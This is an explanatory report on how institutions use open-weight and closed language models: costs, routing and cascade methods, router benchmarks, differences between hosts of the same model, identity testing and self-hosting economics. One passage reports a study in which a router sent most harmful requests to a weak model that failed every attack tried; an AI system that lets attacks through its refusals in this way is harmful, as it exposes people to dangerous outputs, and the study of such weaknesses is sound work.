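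Neither account makes clear whether the 40% refers to tokens, requests or tasks. If it refers to tokens, raising the open-weight share from 40% to 70% would cut the closed-model share from 60% to 30%. AT&T could then double its total token use without buying more closed-model tokens. Holmes's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* describes a plan consistent with this, to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat in the coming years.

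AT&T's daily volume is large for one company, but by early October the gateway OpenRouter was handling about 400 times as much, at least 18 trillion tokens a day. If developers who use agents heavily switched models, they could change the open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic much more than any decision by AT&T could.

The dating app Tinder has a similar problem with costs. In January it expected to spend about $1 million on AI over the year. By July the estimate was $10 million, and its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold rise (机器之心). Tinder has begun sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models, but switching alone probably couldn't undo the increase. If all $10 million went on closed models, and Tinder moved every token to open-weight models at the average price difference on Vercel's gateway in August, it would still pay about $1.3 million.

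Reporters can find companies that switched to open models, such as AT&T and Tinder, more easily than companies that tried one and gave up. Mozilla's survey covers both, and its results are less encouraging. Among 954 professional developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones (Mozilla), a gap that chance would rarely produce in a sample this size. Larger companies did better than smaller ones at getting closed models into production, but not open ones. Mozilla blames tooling rather than capability or budget, while the developers most often name infrastructure costs.

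The gap in production is compatible with the gateways' high token shares. A developer who tries gpt-oss on a laptop for a week counts towards the survey's 79% but adds almost nothing to token counts, while a company with one busy agent in production may add billions of tokens a month. On Vercel's gateway in June, open-weight models processed 29% of tokens, although only about one enterprise customer in eight had one in production. Mozilla published the survey by September, so it doesn't cover the surge that gateways recorded in the autumn, which may have narrowed the gap.

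## How do institutions route requests among models, and what do they gain?

Routing means choosing, for each request, the cheapest model that meets an institution's limits on quality, delay and data handling. AT&T does this when it moves a task to a cheaper open model, and Digital Realty does it when it keeps some company data on its own machines. Routing can keep companies from overspending on easy work. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, as saying that companies using the most advanced models for such work are "chartering a jet to cross the street".

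Limits on delay and data handling are fairly easy to apply, since an institution can measure how long each model takes and find out where it runs. These limits can rule out a model that looks good on price and accuracy. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, on a test of tool use, GLM-4.6 took 32 seconds and a Qwen3 reasoning model took 262, although the two had similar accuracy and cost.

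Quality is harder, because nobody knows whether a summary will be good until a model has written it. Router designers typically set the minimum quality as a share of the best model's score, which can mislead. In *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) point out that if the best model is right 99% of the time, keeping 95% of its score allows accuracy to fall to 94.05%, so errors would rise nearly sixfold, from 1% to 5.95%. The hospital would do better to base its minimum on how many extra bad summaries it can accept.

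### Four ways to choose a model

The simplest method is a list of fixed rules. In a hospital, for example, software might label each request by the department it came from or by whether it contains patient data. The router then sends the request to the model that the rules assign to that label. Requests with patient data might stay on the hospital's own servers, while requests for public leaflets go to the cheapest outside model.

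The length of a request is a poor guide to which model should handle it. "Is this contract valid?" is short but may need legal expertise, as Elbakoury and colleagues note, while extracting every email address from a long document is easy. If requests arrive without labels, a small model can sort them into categories. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router does this, then picks the model with the highest score for the request's category.

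A trained predictor estimates from the request alone which model will do well. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built an early and influential example. They started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Few votes covered any particular pair of models, so they grouped the models into tiers and called the top two tiers strong and the third weak. They then trained several predictors to estimate the probability P that the strong model's answer to a given request would win. The router compares P with a threshold α between 0 and 1:

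- if P ≥ α, the request goes to the strong model;
- if P < α, it goes to the weak model.

Raising α sends fewer requests to the strong model, which lowers the cost. The most expensive predictor added at most 0.4% to the cost of generating answers with GPT-4. One weakness is that a vote records only which answer a person preferred, and the losing answer may still have been good enough.

Ong and colleagues tested routing between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that cost about a hundredth as much. On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, their best router sent 13.4% of requests to GPT-4 and scored 8.8, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4 alone. They report a 3.66-fold saving relative to random routing, which had to send 49% of requests to GPT-4 to reach the same score. At the prices they used, the router would cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4 alone. On exam questions and school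 mathematics, the best routers sent about a third of requests to GPT-4 to score halfway between the two models, while random routing had to send half.

A predictor of whether a model will answer correctly can be accurate on average and still be little help in routing. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model answers 90% of requests correctly and an expensive one 99%. The predictor gives the cheap model a 90% chance of being right on every request, which is accurate on average but doesn't show which requests the model will get wrong. To get 98% of answers right, the institution would have to send 88.9% of requests to the expensive model. Even if the cheap model cost one twenty-fifth as much, the institution would save only about 11% compared with using the expensive model for everything.

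A cascade waits for the cheap model's answer before deciding. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, described how this works with language models:

1. The router sends the request to the cheapest model.
2. A small scoring model reads the request and the answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the router returns the answer.
4. Otherwise, it sends the request to the next model and repeats the check, until it reaches the last model.

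In one FrugalGPT test, models judged from news headlines whether the price of gold was going up, going down, staying level or not mentioned. The router accepted an answer from GPT-J if it scored above 0.96 and from J1-Large if it scored above 0.37, and otherwise used GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4, its strongest model, because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of the headlines. FrugalGPT's best-known figure, a saving of "up to 98%", comes from the same headlines. Answers in this test are much easier to check than a summary of a patient's letter because there are only four possibilities.

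Later cascades have the small model check its own answer, or they generate several answers and escalate the request when those answers disagree, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026). Asking a model whether it can answer a request seems to work badly. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) reports an average score of about 50 for this method, on a scale where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

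With fallback, the institution lists its models in order of preference, and if one returns an error or takes too long, the router tries the next. A hospital using Claude Fable 5 in June could have switched within seconds of the withdrawal, provided it had already tested the second model. The limits on data handling must still apply during fallback. If the hospital's own server breaks down, the router should not send patient letters to an outside host just because it is next on the list.

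Fallback can also protect against an untested host for an open-weight model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that keeps using a trusted host for each kind of task until a cheaper one has passed tests for it.

### What a million requests cost

Suppose an institution sends a million requests a month, each using 2,000 tokens, to a model that costs $10 per million tokens. It pays $20,000 a month. If it instead routes 80% of the requests to a model that costs $1 per million tokens, it pays $1,600 for those and $4,000 for the rest. The total falls to $5,600, saving $14,400 a month.

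The cheaper model makes more mistakes. If it fails on 8% of its 800,000 requests and the expensive model would have failed on 5%, the switch adds 24,000 failures a month. Dividing the saving by the extra failures gives $0.60, so the switch saves money only if an extra failure costs the institution less than that. A badly worded product description might cost less, but a faulty summary that takes a doctor five minutes to correct almost certainly costs more, and one that nobody notices could cost far more.

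Suppose the institution uses a cascade that escalates 25% of requests. The cheap model handles all one million requests for $2,000, and the expensive model handles 250,000 of them again for $5,000. The total is $7,000 before the cost of the check. A tiny scoring model would add little, but using another $1 model to reread each request's 2,000 tokens would add $2,000.

If the cheap model costs c per request, the expensive one costs C, and the router accepts a share a of the cheap model's answers, a cascade costs an average of c + (1 − a)C per request. This is less than C only if a is greater than c/C. Here the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the expensive one, so the cascade saves money if the router accepts more than 10% of the cheap model's answers, and it accepts 75%.

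The cascade costs $1,400 more than sending 80% of requests straight to the cheap model, so it has to prevent some failures to be worthwhile. How many depends entirely on the check. If it holds the extra failures to 10,000 instead of 24,000, the best arrangement depends on the cost of a failure as follows:

| Arrangement | Monthly bill | Extra failures | Best if an extra failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
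| Expensive model for everything | $20,000 | 0 | more than $1.30 |
| Cascade that escalates 25% | $7,000 | 10,000 (assumed) | $0.10 to $1.30 |
| 80% straight to the cheap model | $5,600 | 24,000 | less than $0.10 |

The example also assumes all requests are the same length. Hard requests are often longer, and Elbakoury and colleagues show how much this can reduce the saving. If the 20% that go to the expensive model are five times as long as the others, and the monthly total is still two billion tokens, the bill is $12,000 instead of $5,600. An institution should therefore estimate its saving from the tokens in each group, not the number of requests.

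### How well do routers do in tests?

The savings in independent tests are smaller than those in the early papers. In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve routers, three of them commercial, on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. They compared each router with the best model it could choose. Most routers cost about as much as using that model for everything, because they relied on it too often. Two of the better ones, CARROT and the vLLM Semantic Router, cut costs by about 35% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. Another router, NIRT-BERT, cost nearly four times as much as its best model and was no more accurate.

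LLMRouterBench covers 21 datasets, 33 models and ten routers. In its cost tests, GPT-5 was the most accurate single model. The best routers matched its accuracy for up to 31.7% less money or beat it by up to 4%. Several other routers could not match it at any price. OpenRouter's automatic router, which chose from a different set of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5.

A saving of about a third is far below the 72% in the worked example. LLMRouterBench left out datasets that the newest models find easy and counted a saving only if accuracy didn't fall. An institution with a lot of easy work, or one that can tolerate more errors, could save much more.

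The other part of LLMRouterBench ignores cost and tests routing among twenty small models of about seven billion parameters each. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) puts the average scores side by side:

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice for each question | 48.79 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
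| A correct model for each question, if there is one, chosen in hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router gains about four points over the best single model, but choosing one model for each dataset gains about five. This suggests that routers mostly learn broad distinctions, such as mathematics versus programming, as Li and colleagues also conclude. An institution often knows the task already from the software that sends the request, such as its letter software or coding tool. It could test several models on a sample of each task and write a fixed rule that sends the task to the best one. The score of 73.10 for choosing by dataset is slightly too high, since the best models were picked after seeing the test results, but a hospital that runs its own trial should get much of the benefit without a trained router.

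Simple routing methods also do well. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on five benchmarks. One of the simplest, nearest-neighbour routing, finds past requests that resemble the new one and picks the model that did best on them. It came within 0.4 percentage points of the best method on every benchmark. Even the best methods scored 11 to 29 points below a perfect choice of model for each question.

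Questions that only a few models could answer made up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of that gap. The routers kept choosing the models that were strongest overall, even when a usually weaker model was right. Training on about thirteen times as many questions, with larger text-reading models and further tuning, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The researchers suggest letting the router see part of a model's answer before choosing, which would make the router more like a cascade.

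A router's results can also change with the test. GraphRouter scores 70.29 in LLMRouterBench, beating the best single model. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), it scores 65.42, well below the 70.87 for always using the largest model, while the paper's own router scores 73.57. A hospital should be wary of tests run by a router's designers, and should compare any router with its best single model and with a simple rule for each task.

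### What goes wrong

Routers can send a request to a strong model because of its subject, even when the request is easy. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three of the RouteLLM routers on simple requests that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one. The routers sent at least 92% of the simple programming requests and 98% of the simple arithmetic to the strong model. A commercial router on Amazon Bedrock, choosing between a small and a large Llama model, sent 32% of the simple programming requests and 70% of the simple arithmetic to the large model.

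These mistakes waste money, but Kassem and colleagues found a more dangerous mistake in the opposite direction. One router sent 96% of harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral 7B, which failed to resist any of the attacks they tried. GPT-4o, the strong model, completely blocked two of the three types of attack. The router had learned which answers people prefer, which doesn't predict which model will refuse a dangerous request.

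Misjudgements can also be concentrated in one group of people. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but always wrong about one type of drug interaction. It would meet a target of 99% average accuracy while failing every patient with that question. A predictor trained mostly on the majority language may similarly misjudge requests in minority languages. The hospital can set a separate minimum accuracy for each department and language, and require the strong model for questions about drug interactions.

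Automatic checks are unreliable when they measure the wrong thing. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of software that extracts details from an invoice and confirms that the date is valid and the total is a number, so an invented date or a wrong total would pass. A model used as a grader may also be biased. Ong and colleagues added about 120,000 training examples in which GPT-4 judged its own answers against Mixtral's. They took steps to reduce bias, but a grader that favours its own style would train the router to overuse GPT-4, the more expensive model. He and colleagues found that systematic bias in the grader undermined their router, and they recommend audits and test questions with known answers.

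In the hospital's audit, doctors check a random sample of the summaries the cascade accepted. The sample has to be fairly large. If doctors find ten bad summaries among 500, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to nearly 4%, or about 8,000 to 27,000 failures across the 750,000 accepted answers in the worked example.

A router that worked at launch may also become outdated as requests change. When Ong and colleagues trained their routers only on Chatbot Arena votes, they routed exam questions about as well as random choice. Adding some 1,500 exam questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, cut the share of requests that needed GPT-4 from about half to about 35%. This suggests that an institution could improve a router by labeling a modest number of its own requests. In a cascade, a fall in the share of answers accepted is the warning sign. If it dropped from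 75% to 40% in the worked example, the bill would double from $7,000 to $14,000.

Prices also change, as DeepSeek's did in August. If the price of the $1 model in the example rose to $4, sending it 80% of requests would save $9,600 instead of $14,400, and this routing would be worthwhile only if each extra failure cost less than $0.40.

Prompts are another obstacle, because instructions that work well with one model may give worse results or a different format with another. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that customers kept using older open-weight models after newer versions came out. They suggest the reason is that customers had already tuned their prompts and tested their software with the older ones. An institution that routes among five models may need five versions of each prompt, and must retest them whenever a model changes, which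 is a good reason to keep the list short. LLMRouterBench also shows diminishing returns from adding models, and a few well-chosen ones can do better than a larger random set.

Agents make routing harder still, because a task may take dozens of steps and the router can change models between them. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) describes an agent that starts each step with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one if the cheap model repeatedly answers in the wrong format or keeps choosing the same action. These signs are easy to detect, but a well-formatted mistake early in the task may not trigger a switch, and a stronger model that takes over later will start from work that contains it.

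Switching models can also cost more than the price list suggests, because a model that hasn't already read the text has no cache of it and must process it all at full price. Suppose an agent has built up 86,200 tokens of context, the October average on OpenRouter. Rereading it costs about 11 cents with a model that charges $10 per million tokens and discounts cached text by seven-eighths. The first step with a $1 model costs about 9 cents, with nothing cached. The switch saves very little unless the cheaper model also handles many of the steps that follow. Switching from the $1 model to the $10 model costs 86 cents for the first step.

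### Who sets the threshold?

No formula determines how many errors an institution should accept. In the worked example, the expensive model costs 1.8 cents more per request. If a failure costs $0.60, using that model is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of failure by more than three percentage points (0.018/0.60). If a failure costs $6, a reduction of more than 0.3 points is enough. Whoever owns the router chooses the cost assigned to a failure, directly or through a threshold like α, and so decides how much to save at the risk of more errors.

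A hospital that runs its own router can set a high penalty for failure on medication questions and a low one on questions about canteen menus. It can record which model answered each request, trace a run of bad summaries to one model and change the rule the same day. It also has to do the testing, labelling and auditing, and someone has to be responsible for the result.

When the router is part of a provider's product, the provider makes these choices. The router inside GPT-5 selects only among OpenAI's models. In RouterArena, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at every level of difficulty, but Lu and colleagues attribute its much higher cost to this restriction. Microsoft's Azure router also supported only OpenAI models when they tested it. OpenRouter's automatic router did not let customers choose its models when Li and colleagues tested it. Some commercial routers don't reveal which model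 produced an answer, so customers can't check whether one model is causing most of the errors.

The provider's interests may also differ from the customer's. Under a fixed monthly subscription, a provider that moved 80% of the requests in the worked example to the cheap model would keep the $14,400, while the customer dealt with 24,000 more failures. A provider that charges by the token is instead tempted to use an expensive model when a cheap one would do. Competition and reputation limit both practices, but they are hard to notice for a customer who can't see the routing.

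An institution can also write its own rules and have an outside gateway apply them. This saves it from building the software and connecting to each supplier, but all its requests then depend on one company. Concentrating requests this way also makes the gateway attractive to attackers. The company can also be sold. Stripe, the payments company, bought the gateway OpenRouter in August 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion, according to Gillin.

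A router can work entirely with closed models, but the institution has to repeat its tests and reset its thresholds whenever a supplier changes a model. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the test results stay valid until the hospital changes the model or how it runs, or until the letters change.

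## Is the same open-weight model the same service at every host?

An institution that uses an open-weight model without self-hosting it still has to choose a host, and the same model can perform very differently at two hosts. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b at several hosts on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the median score over 32 runs was 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models.

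Azure scored low because it ignored a setting that lets customers ask gpt-oss for more or less reasoning. It was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, which always used medium reasoning. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days. Willison had found no explanation for Amazon's low score, which fell from 83.3% in the first results to 80% on 20 August.

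### Where the differences come from

Quantization is the best-known cause of differences between hosts, and some hosts sell quantized models under names such as "Turbo". *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120b. The six with labels such as Turbo, Fast or FP8 (eight bits per weight) scored an average of 9 points lower on AIME 2025 than the 13 it classes as full-precision. Quantization may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI released most of this model's weights only in a four-bit format (Kundel, 2025, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*), so an eight-bit copy need not be less precise than the original. The labels are also unreliable, since He and colleagues found that hosts advertising the same precision could differ sharply in accuracy.

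Hosts also differ in how much text the model can handle at once. In *Token Arena*, the longest input on which gpt-oss-120b stayed at least 90% accurate ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens across hosts. The hospital's 40,000-token cancer histories would fit within this limit at every host, but a 110,000-token patient record would be too long for some hosts to handle reliably.

Chat formatting causes less obvious faults. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show whose turn it is, and the host's software has to reproduce that format for every request. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM with 4,000 requests. Many should have led the model to make a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as search a database. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls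 and the vLLM copy produced 218.

The main fault was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. A second fault put stray brackets and quotation marks into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty. Moonshot corrected the formatting files that come with the weights, and valid tool calls rose to 1,007 without any change to the weights. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these with software that blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM lacked this software at the time.

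Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives November 2025 results from the same kind of test at many hosts. The table shows the share of tool calls with a valid format for two versions of the model.

| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

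DeepInfra made no errors with one version but made errors in about one call in eight with the other, while AtlasCloud did much better with the newer version. A host's reputation with one model is therefore a weak guide to how it will run the next. Some hosts also made calls at the wrong times. Nebius's copy of K2 0905, for example, made 644 calls, while Moonshot's own service made 1,274. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, but it has published its test program and half of the requests, so others can check the results.

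Hosts may also add safety filters or rewrite prompts, so one host might block a letter about an overdose that another would summarise.

Any of these things can change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, including some that run open-weight models. The changes are only suspected because the researchers could not see inside the services.

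### The AI Ping study

Even hosts that give equally good answers can differ in speed and reliability, especially under heavy load. Li and colleagues studied this with data from AI Ping, a service that listed 29 competing hosts and routed requests to hosts on that list. The data included a sample of requests from October to December 2025, along with the hosts' prices, measured speeds and compatibility test results.

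They define a hosted service by its model version, host, request format, context limit, price, speed, reliability and time of measurement. Because the time of measurement is part of the definition, the hospital can't assume that a test from October still holds in December.

Some hosts answered more than a million requests and were slow on under 0.3% of them, while others handled fewer requests and were slow on nearly 5%. Li and colleagues don't publish the threshold for "slow". Some hosts could also mark a failed request as successful and return an empty response. Unless the hospital's software checks for this, it could file a blank summary.

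Demand in the sample was concentrated on a few models. Among the 16 model families shown, the largest received 32.0% of requests and the top five received 87.4%. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when requests are spread equally across families and close to 1 when one family receives nearly all of them, was 0.693. These figures describe only AI Ping's customers. Popular models were easy to find, and 24 of the 29 hosts offered some version of DeepSeek.

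An institution may have fewer hosts to choose from than this suggests, because a host has to accept the request format its software uses. Among 18 hosts Li and colleagues tested, an average of 12.2 offered a given model through OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 through Anthropic's.

Li and colleagues also estimated what customers gain from routing among hosts of one model. For about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B, routing cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan at the developer's official price. For about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised the average speed of text generation by about 90% over the developer's own service.

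Neither comparison shows that the answers were equally good. A cheaper host might have quantized the model more heavily, and the cost comparison doesn't count retries or answers cut short. The saving on Qwen3-32B may also be unusually large, since most of the prices Li and colleagues collected for popular models were within 5% of the official ones. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe routing is useful. They disclose this and say the results don't show that any host or routing policy is best in general.

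### Certifying a host for each task

He and colleagues checked the answers by sending questions with known answers to the same models at competing hosts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored between 56% and 96% across 11 hosts. The cheapest host charged $0.21 per million tokens and scored 96%, while the one that scored 56% charged $1.27. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the host that charged $1.27 scored 78%, only six points below the best, so a buyer who tested only knowledge would have missed the fault. Across all their large tests, higher-priced hosts were usually faster, but price had almost no relation to accuracy.

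Their router, FACET, therefore tests each host separately for each kind of task:

1. All requests start at an anchor, a trusted host that may be expensive.
2. FACET sends test questions to cheaper hosts, but no user requests yet.
3. It certifies a host for a task after at least 12 marked answers, if the host's accuracy is within 8 points of the best host's and no more than 3 points below the required minimum.
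4. It moves that task to the cheapest certified host, keeps checking the answers and withdraws the certificate if accuracy falls.

A host that gets ten of twelve answers right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 55% to 95%. When He and colleagues tried FACET on live hosts, it wrongly rejected some because the samples were small, so they raised the minimum to 20 and changed the rule to allow for this uncertainty.

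The live run lasted 36 hours and used 12 hosts of Llama 3.3 70B. FACET handled 538 requests, all taken from standard tests, and sent 130 test questions to candidate hosts. The average price fell from $0.92 per million tokens over the first hundred requests to $0.21 after the first three hundred. Including the test questions, the run cost 57.1% less than sending every request to the anchor, and 88.3% of the answers were correct. This shows that certification can work on real hosts, but the run was small, costing less than eight cents in total. No host got worse during the run, so it didn't test whether FACET would detect a decline.

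FACET also depends on the grader. Random marking errors mostly waste money, because hosts fail to qualify and requests stay with the anchor. A grader that favours a bad host is more dangerous. Suppose the best host is right 96% of the time and a bad one 56%, so that a host must appear at least 88% accurate to qualify. The bad host appears 78% accurate and fails if the grader passes half of its wrong answers, but appears 95.6% accurate and qualifies if the grader passes 90% of them.

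He and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded answers from one model on one test. The table shows the share of requests that went to a host below the required standard when the cheapest host was bad from the start.

| Wrong answers that the grader passes | Grader marks the test questions | Test questions have known answers | Known answers, plus an audit of 5% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
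| 50% | 0.79% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 4.33% | 0.31% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 4.97% | 0.43% |

Known answers helped much less when a host got worse after FACET had certified it. With a grader that passed 90% of wrong answers, 33.3% of requests still went to a substandard host, and the audit reduced this to 7.1%.

### Testing whether a host runs the published weights

Tests with known answers show whether a host is good enough, but not whether it runs the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats checking the model's identity as a two-sample problem. The buyer runs the same prompts on the published weights and on the host's service, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

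Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit". The published weights answer "apple" five times and "banana" five times, and the host answers "apple" nine times and "banana" once. The test compares how often answers agree within each set with how often they agree across the two sets:

- two answers from the published weights agree 44% of the time;
- two answers from the host agree 80% of the time;
- one answer from each agrees 50% of the time.

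The difference score is 0.44 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24. It would average close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To see whether 0.24 could be chance, the buyer repeatedly shuffles all 20 answers into two random groups of ten and recalculates the score. About 14% of the shuffles give a score at least this high, so one prompt isn't enough evidence. Gao, Liang and Guestrin use 20 to 25 prompts with about ten answers to each. For longer answers, they count the positions at which two texts match.

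In simulations, their test detected quantized or watermarked models 77.4% of the time (the median), with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a host recognise its own text later. They then tested 31 services running Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and 11 differed from Meta's weights. Perplexity failed every test. In one example, the published weights continued a sentence about a book in three different ways, while all three of Perplexity's answers gave the same publisher and the year 1988. (Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, but the researchers shared nothing with any host before publishing.)

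A failed test shows only that the answers differ, so the hospital would still have to check the quality of its summaries. Passing the test doesn't prove that the service is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to resellers of closed models and found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of mathematics problems, but warns that this result doesn't certify the resellers.

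Open weights make the test more useful because the buyer can produce the comparison answers independently, instead of having to get them from the developer's service, as with a closed model.

### Checks from developers

Some developers now publish tests for hosts. OpenAI's August 2025 test checks whether gpt-oss calls the right tools and whether the host returns responses in the right format. Kundel says a host should have no invalid requests and score above 90% both for succeeding in at least one of several attempts and for succeeding in all of them. The test catches only major faults, so OpenAI also supplies the programs for rerunning its mathematics, science and health tests.

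Moonshot released a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the strange test scores users had reported came from hosts or users choosing the wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token. The new tests check those settings first, then image reading, long answers, tool calls and programming. They include long mathematics answers because these expose quantization damage and memory faults that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a small institution would probably rely on the results Moonshot plans to publish.

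### What a buyer can do

The contract should name the checkpoint, meaning the specific version of the published files, and the precision at which the host will run it. Moonshot changed Kimi K2's formatting files without renaming the model, so the model's name alone is not enough. The contract can also fix the context limit and default settings, and require notice before any change. An institution that buys through a gateway should also specify the host and turn off automatic switching to hosts it hasn't tested.

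The hospital then needs a fixed test set of its own letters, with patients' details removed. The set should include long letters and any tool calls the hospital's software uses. The hospital should run it through the same account and settings as its daily work, and keep it private so that a host can't as easily treat the test differently from real requests. At the earlier example's price of $0.50 per million tokens, 300 letters of 3,000 tokens each would cost 45 cents. The main expense is the doctors' time checking the summaries, although software can at least check that every dose in a summary also appears in the letter. Even if a host gets every dose right in 300 letters, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

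Testing hosts once is not enough, because the cheapest acceptable host can change. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days, it had changed in 4 of 17 cases, and a month later in 2 of 18. The causes included changes in availability, usage limits, a host leaving the market and one drop in quality.

Between full tests, the hospital can run a cheaper automatic check. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* requests a single token and records the probabilities the model gave the possible choices. The paper estimates that this costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. It works only if the host reveals those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the model alters how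 often each appears. If either check indicates a change, the hospital should rerun its letters before trusting new summaries. It should already have tested a second host as a fallback.

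## What does it take for an institution to run models itself?

An institution that self-hosts a model doesn't have to check whether an outside host has changed it. But it has to provide machines large enough for the model and pay for them even when no one is using them. It also needs people to keep the service running.

### How much memory a model needs

A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in GPU memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 32 billion parameters needs 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 16 GB at four bits. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would need about 550 GB at four bits. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB each, so Ergo would need at least seven, and Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte download, at least 20.

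The GPUs also have to hold a cache of past calculations for every request in progress. In a standard design, each layer of the model has several "heads", which compare tokens in parallel. For every token, each head stores a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, the information passed on to them. The memory per token is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

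Suppose a 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 two-byte numbers each. Each token takes 262,144 bytes of memory, or about 0.26 MB. One of the hospital's 3,000-token letters takes 0.8 GB, and a 40,000-token cancer history takes 10.5 GB. The table shows how many requests one 80 GB GPU could handle at once.

| | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits |
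|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Memory left for caches | 16 GB | 64 GB |
| Letters at once (3,000 tokens) | 20 | 81 |
| Cancer histories at once (40,000 tokens) | 1 | 6 |
| Agent requests at once (86,200 tokens) | 0 | 2 |

These numbers are slightly too high because the software that runs the model also needs some memory. Some newer models have much smaller caches, so the hospital should repeat the calculation for the model it plans to use.

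*Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026), a comparison of seven German government AI systems, found that the state of Hesse runs one model, Mixtral 8x7B, on five GPUs. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, which take about 93 GB at 16 bits each, so it wouldn't fit on one 80 GB GPU without quantization. Hesse uses a sixth GPU to index documents for search.

An institution should test models on its own work and choose one before buying GPUs. Dalerci and colleagues have often seen German public-sector institutions choose based on media coverage or a preference for domestic developers instead.

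### What a million tokens cost

The cost of self-hosting depends mostly on how busy the machines are:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $20 an hour and can produce 5,000 tokens a second, or 18 million an hour. If it always runs at full capacity, a million tokens cost $1.11. At 10% of capacity, a million tokens cost $11.11, because the same $20 produces only 1.8 million tokens. Even if staff used the server's full capacity for 40 hours a week and left it idle the rest of the time, its average use would be only 24%, and a million tokens would cost $4.67.

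A server needs many simultaneous requests to run at full capacity. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, the server needs about 100 requests in progress to reach 5,000 tokens a second. The GPUs read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one read can serve many requests at once, so the hundredth request adds little to the server's running cost. Commercial hosts can combine requests from thousands of customers, a volume few hospitals or universities can match.

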